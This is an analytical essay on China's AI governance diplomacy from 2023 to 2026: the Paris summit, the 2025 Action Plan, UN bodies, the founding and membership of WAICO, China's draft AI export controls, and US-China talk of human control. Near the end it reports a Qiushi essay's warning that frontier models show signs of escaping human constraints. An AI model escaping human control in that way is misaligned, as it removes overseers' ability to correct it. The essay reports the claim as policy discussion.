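China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reports that representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, Britain and France, attended the group's first meeting. That figure doesn't show how many countries joined the group, which is a much greater commitment than attending a meeting. In April 2025 the two chairs were still sending UN members questionnaires to ask what they expected of the group.

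### Paris and the change in American policy

Washington and Beijing sponsored each other's resolutions until Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Basu summarizes Vance as saying that the American priority was to win the AI race and that worries about safety were a hindrance.

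Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off and would favour large established companies. He also warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments, which he said use AI for censorship and surveillance and sell cheap technology to gain control over their customers' infrastructure. About 60 countries and organizations, including China, endorsed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

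China used the summit to present itself as a partner on safety. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, cited both the Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration there, in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. She was also one of the leading figures in a new body that launched on the summit's sidelines, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders described it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up after Bletchley. (The Chinese name puts development before safety.)

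*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. The association's main job is to represent China abroad. Several members test models for dangerous capabilities, but the association itself does not appear to, and it imposes no requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues think that many of the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably supports the association more because it wants to take part in global discussions. I would add that the association also shows some flexibility, since China was willing to discuss frontier risks outside the UN, its usual choice of venue.

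The US government published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, three days before China published a plan with a similar name. The US government promised faster innovation, more infrastructure at home and more exports of American technology. It also aimed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, objecting that many of these bodies had proposed burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

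The American concern about Chinese influence has some basis. Basu, who is critical of both governments, thinks a Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest for users anywhere in the world. But countering China in international bodies requires diplomats and proposals. The administration cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy, and Basu finds no diplomatic agenda in the plan beyond opposing China. That left China with less competition for the support of countries that wanted help with AI.

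### The Action Plan of July 2025

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. Guests came from 73 countries and regions, but the plan was again a conference document, with no list of states that adopted it. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, said the aim was to turn international consensus into "concrete actions". The thirteen points of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) contain more practical detail than the eleven proposals of 2023.

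| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Testing by risk level | Also shared information on threats, emergency response, and mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| Open source | Public access to AI technology | Cross-border communities and shared documentation, with open flow for "non-sensitive" technology |
| Standards | Broad consensus | Work through three named international standards bodies |
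| Developing countries | Cooperation and assistance | Computing power, data centres, joint laboratories, training and data sets |
| United Nations | Discussions on an institution to govern AI | Support for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue |
| Energy and water | No provision | Joint efficiency standards and low-power chips |
| Public services | No provision | Early use in health care, education and transport, with regular safety assessments |
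| Trade restrictions | Opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" | A general aim to "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Interference and disinformation | Opposition to both | No provision |
| Military AI | Prudence, especially from major countries | No provision |

Much of this is still not very concrete. The Action Plan has no budget, deadlines or agency in charge, and many of its sentences use verbs such as "explore" and "encourage". Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, is sympathetic to China's emphasis on putting AI to use widely instead of racing for breakthroughs, but calls the pledges on green computing "largely aspirational" because nobody has to account for carbon emissions or submit to independent checks.

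The Action Plan omits military AI and the earlier complaints about coercion and interference. Military AI had probably just moved elsewhere, since *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, a list of official documents from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a separate paper on the subject that China submitted to the UN in April 2025. The complaints moved into speeches, such as the one in which Ma attacked "unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism" on the day the Action Plan was released. A document without these accusations is easier for other governments to welcome, including those that buy from both China and the United States.

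The six "common values", which include democracy and freedom, are also missing. The demand that AI always remain under human control is missing too, although Wang had repeated it in 2024 and "controllability" remains. Respect for national sovereignty also remains, and transparency, which China had called for in its 2022 ethics paper but left out of the Initiative, returns.

### The UN bodies and the proposal for WAICO

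The Action Plan supported a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, both of which the UN was already working to create. UN members had agreed to them when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the General Assembly set them up in August 2025. The panel's scientists assess the evidence on AI, while the Dialogue gives governments and others a regular place to discuss policy. Neither can make binding rules, so they are a modest version of the institution "to govern AI" that China had wanted the UN to discuss.

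China still backed them. At the launch of the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, in a second set of *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma called the decision a significant step forward. He said AI governance could not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations" and urged states not to stretch the idea of national security too far, a familiar Chinese objection to US export controls. Two days earlier, China had announced another programme, on using AI across the economy and society, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025).

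Speaking in Shanghai on 26 July, the day the Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang announced China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ma said that afternoon that its goals were to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help the Global South build capacity, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters, and Ma said it hoped to use the city's "first mover advantage".

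In the Initiative, China had supported discussing an institution within the UN framework, but WAICO would be a separate body. Ma tried to reconcile the two by promising that WAICO would complement the UN, which would remain the "main channel" for AI governance. Basu suspects a more strategic purpose and expects China to build agreement among WAICO's members, then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Both accounts could be true, since states often caucus in smaller groups before a UN negotiation. WAICO's coordination of rules and standards, however, could compete with the UN's own work.

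Xi raised the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea. He said he hoped WAICO would provide the world with "public goods on AI". Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes this as the first time China's top leader had formally put the idea to a multilateral summit. APEC includes the United States and many of the developing economies that China hoped to recruit. Xi was asking APEC's members to support an organization whose membership, budget and powers were still undecided.

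## The Shanghai organization of 2026 and how the Initiative has been judged

Twenty-nine states, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Xi announced WAICO the next day, when he opened the World AI Conference. He presented the organization as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (李, 2026).

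### Who joined and who did not

In the year between China's proposal of WAICO and the signing, no country formally announced that it would join. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists ten African signatories, including Ethiopia and Cameroon, and twelve Asian ones, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Laos and four of the five Central Asian republics. It also lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Pakistan and Laos each sent a deputy prime minister. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for public management, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

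Eight more states signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. The names come from *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. On 9 November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members but did not name the latest one.

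The United States, Canada, Britain and the members of the European Union did not join. The published names do not include India, Japan or South Korea either. China therefore seems to be the only member whose companies build models close to the most capable in the world. WAICO can help its members use AI, but it cannot set rules for the American companies that lead the field.

### What the agreement commits members to

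No full text of the agreement seems to have been published, so outsiders rely on official summaries. The Foreign Ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the "people-centered" principle. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, says in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO's main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make AI systems interoperable and support open source. The work on standards could matter most, because a country that adopts a technical standard tends to buy products that fit it.

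Xinhua reported on 19 July that the agreement covers the organization's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, but did not explain how members will vote or who will pay. Members are supposed to act on the principle of "sovereign equality", which suggests either one vote for each state or decisions by consensus. But a large contributor can have great influence under either rule, and China, as founder and host, will probably be the largest contributor.

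Members' obligations appear to be light. Xinhua calls WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says joining will not affect a country's dealings with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. The official summaries do not mention inspections, limits on dangerous systems or penalties.

Signing was also only the first step for at least some members. Under the general law of treaties, a state that signs an agreement subject to ratification must not undermine its purpose, but does not yet have to carry it out. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, through a one-sentence decision by the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress on 6 November. Russia came next. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, and the government published it on 18 November, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti.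 The decree requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, so China probably keeps the official record of who has joined.

These are the only two acceptances reported by early December 2026. The official summaries do not give the number needed for the agreement to enter into force, and China does not appear to have announced a secretary-general. In November the Foreign Ministry was still promising to work towards helping the organization start operating.

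### Is WAICO faithful to the United Nations?

In the Initiative, China supported discussing an AI institution within the UN framework. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system. Guterres nevertheless called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

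Guterres's compliment was real but fairly limited. A secretary-general has good reason to be polite about a host's new organization, particularly one that promises to support the UN. In the same speech, he said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO, with 38 members, does not meet that standard. The UN's Global Dialogue, which held its first meeting in Geneva that month, comes much closer because it is open to every member state.

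Guterres also used the occasion to promote the UN's plans. Caixin Global reports that he mentioned a UN network for AI capacity-building, which more than 20 countries including China had joined, and said the UN would soon propose a development fund for AI. He wanted countries to recognize one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. WAICO plans to work on both capacity-building and standards, so it could carry out some of this agenda or compete with it.

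China's own arguments make the overlap harder to defend. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), a report by a team at the Fudan centre, notes that the BRICS leaders adopted a declaration in 2025 that rejected "fragmentation and duplication" in AI governance and put the UN at the centre. China endorsed that declaration and proposed WAICO in the same month. In November 2026 Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, defended WAICO on the grounds that AI governance was badly fragmented, but another organization with partial membership would not obviously reduce that fragmentation.

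WAICO does not breach the Initiative, in which China did not promise to work only through the UN, but it departs from what most readers would have expected in 2023. The UN's AI bodies belong to all member states and move slowly, while WAICO gives China a headquarters at home and members that accepted its invitation. According to Xinhua, the organization will explore cooperation with the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. Guterres's description will look right if WAICO's members take their standards to the established international bodies for approval, but not if they adopt their own and treat them as settled.

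### Has the Global South accepted it?

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries bought Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars but had neither explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy nor backed its proposed new institutions. This was accurate at the time, but the point about institutions was out of date two months later, because governments had by then backed one by signing its founding agreement.

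Not counting China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia, at most 33 of the founding members are developing countries, out of roughly 130 in the world. Most of the 143 states that sponsored China's UN resolution in 2024 have not joined its Shanghai organization.

The countries that joined WAICO gave up very little. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, for example, signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in June, according to Казахстанская правда's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). He signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office. Tokayev presumably saw no contradiction between the two agreements, and there is none under the terms Xinhua describes.

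This fits Basu's broader argument better than the narrower claim about institutions. Basu expected developing countries to deal with China, the United States and Europe at once, taking what was useful and avoiding ideological commitments. They can do that inside WAICO. By signing, several dozen governments showed that they want a share of what China is offering and do not mind being seen with it. Only a contested vote, or a burdensome standard that members had to adopt, would show whether Brazil or Indonesia also shares China's views on sovereignty.

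The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* makes a harsher prediction. The commentary was published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department. It compares WAICO with a treaty against weapons in outer space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few states supported the treaty, even among those that wanted binding rules. The comparison has not held up well so far, since WAICO attracted 38 signatories within four months. WAICO may have done better largely because it requires much less of states than the space treaty, which would have restricted what they could do with their armed forces.

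### State control or wider access?

Basu and The Strategist both think China is exporting its political values along with its technology. Basu calls diplomacy at the UN and technical help abroad "two sides of the same coin", because the help increases China's material power and the diplomacy makes state control of AI more respectable. The Strategist expects Chinese norms to ignore universal principles such as human rights. Chinese officials say they are helping poorer countries obtain a technology that a few rich countries would otherwise keep for themselves.

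Xi's promises in July are the best available test of the Chinese case. He pledged 5,000 places for developing countries on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and AI application centres with six regional organizations, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also promised 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

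The 5,000 places are far more than China offered in its first two seminars under the 2024 resolution, but they come to about eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries. That could help a ministry where nobody understands AI procurement or regulation, though it will not give a country an AI industry.

Yao, one of the Fudan researchers, argues that cooperation should leave countries with their own computing infrastructure, trained people, models in local languages and tools for testing safety, so that they do not become dependent in a new way. On this view, selling equipment, providing access to platforms and running short courses is not enough. By that demanding standard, the training places are a modest start. The regional centres could do more, depending on what China puts in them. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the conference for wider access to advanced models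 and computing power, but Xi's pledges included no computing power.

One of Yao's own examples shows how access can come with dependence. The report praises Malaysia for building a "sovereign" AI system on Chinese chips and open models from DeepSeek. Malaysian engineers can examine and modify an open model, and keep using it even if relations with China deteriorate. Users who have the skills and want to can also retrain it to discuss subjects that its developer suppressed, which partly answers Basu's worry about censorship built into Chinese models. But Malaysia has no comparable freedom with the chips, and it will need to replace them and add more.

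There is little evidence so far that WAICO itself spreads state control, mainly because the organization has hardly done anything. Its membership gives critics some reason for concern, because Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Laos, Russia and Vietnam all restrict political speech and are unlikely to insist on protecting it in a common standard. But they restricted speech before WAICO existed, and Basu attributes the worldwide spread of online controls primarily to domestic politics, not to copying China. Brazil's membership also makes it harder to call the organization a club of autocracies.

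The first standards or model policies that WAICO issues will reveal more than its speeches. China accepted references to human rights in its 2024 resolution to get the support of the whole General Assembly, but it does not need Western votes in Shanghai. The ministry's summary of the agreement, like the Initiative, mentions humanity but not human rights.

### China's own export controls

The Strategist quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to foreign models, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". If he is right, China's enthusiasm for open exchange should weaken as its own technology becomes worth protecting. On 16 October 2026, two days before the Initiative's third anniversary, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters.

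The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

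This is hard to reconcile with the English text of the Initiative. The Chinese text condemns only "malicious" obstruction, so China can answer that it is preventing misuse, but Washington can defend its chip controls the same way. Xi had attacked the "overstretching" of national security in AI only three months before his government published its draft.

The Chinese draft controls are not equivalent to the American rules, which kept China from buying hardware it could not make itself. The draft would leave much useful technology available. Its exemption for published work is consistent with the Initiative's support for open source and protects countries that already rely on Chinese open models.

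The government could still delay or refuse the release of a future open model that used a listed technology, because the model would need a licence, even if a simplified one. A developing country's government could freely use a restricted Chinese model through an interface that the Chinese company controls, but the company might need permission to install the same model in that government's own data centre. This may encourage the dependence that Yao warns against. China has not finished the list, and its effects will depend largely on how strictly officials apply it.

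### Human control in 2026

In his July 2026 speech, Xi revived the demand for human control that China had left out of its Action Plan, according to The Strategist. At the same conference, Tokayev warned that AI's capabilities were outpacing people's collective ability to understand, assess and regulate it, as Казахстанская правда reported. But the three priorities that Xinhua listed for WAICO two days later did not include preventing a loss of control. They were capacity-building, practical cooperation between suppliers and users of AI, and support for the UN.

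By November the subject had become more urgent in Beijing. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In the Initiative, China had mentioned only "unpredictable risks".

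An essay in Qiushi shows officials what they may safely say and worry about, although it does not make policy. This one also clarifies the Initiative's ambiguous phrase "human control", because the danger it describes is that nobody would be in charge.

Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase from the Initiative, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks.

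If Bessent's account is correct, China accepted something in a private conversation with the United States that was more specific than the Initiative's general call for prudence over military AI. The United States does not belong to WAICO or any other AI body China has founded. Neither government has said how it would check whether the other was keeping its AI systems under control.
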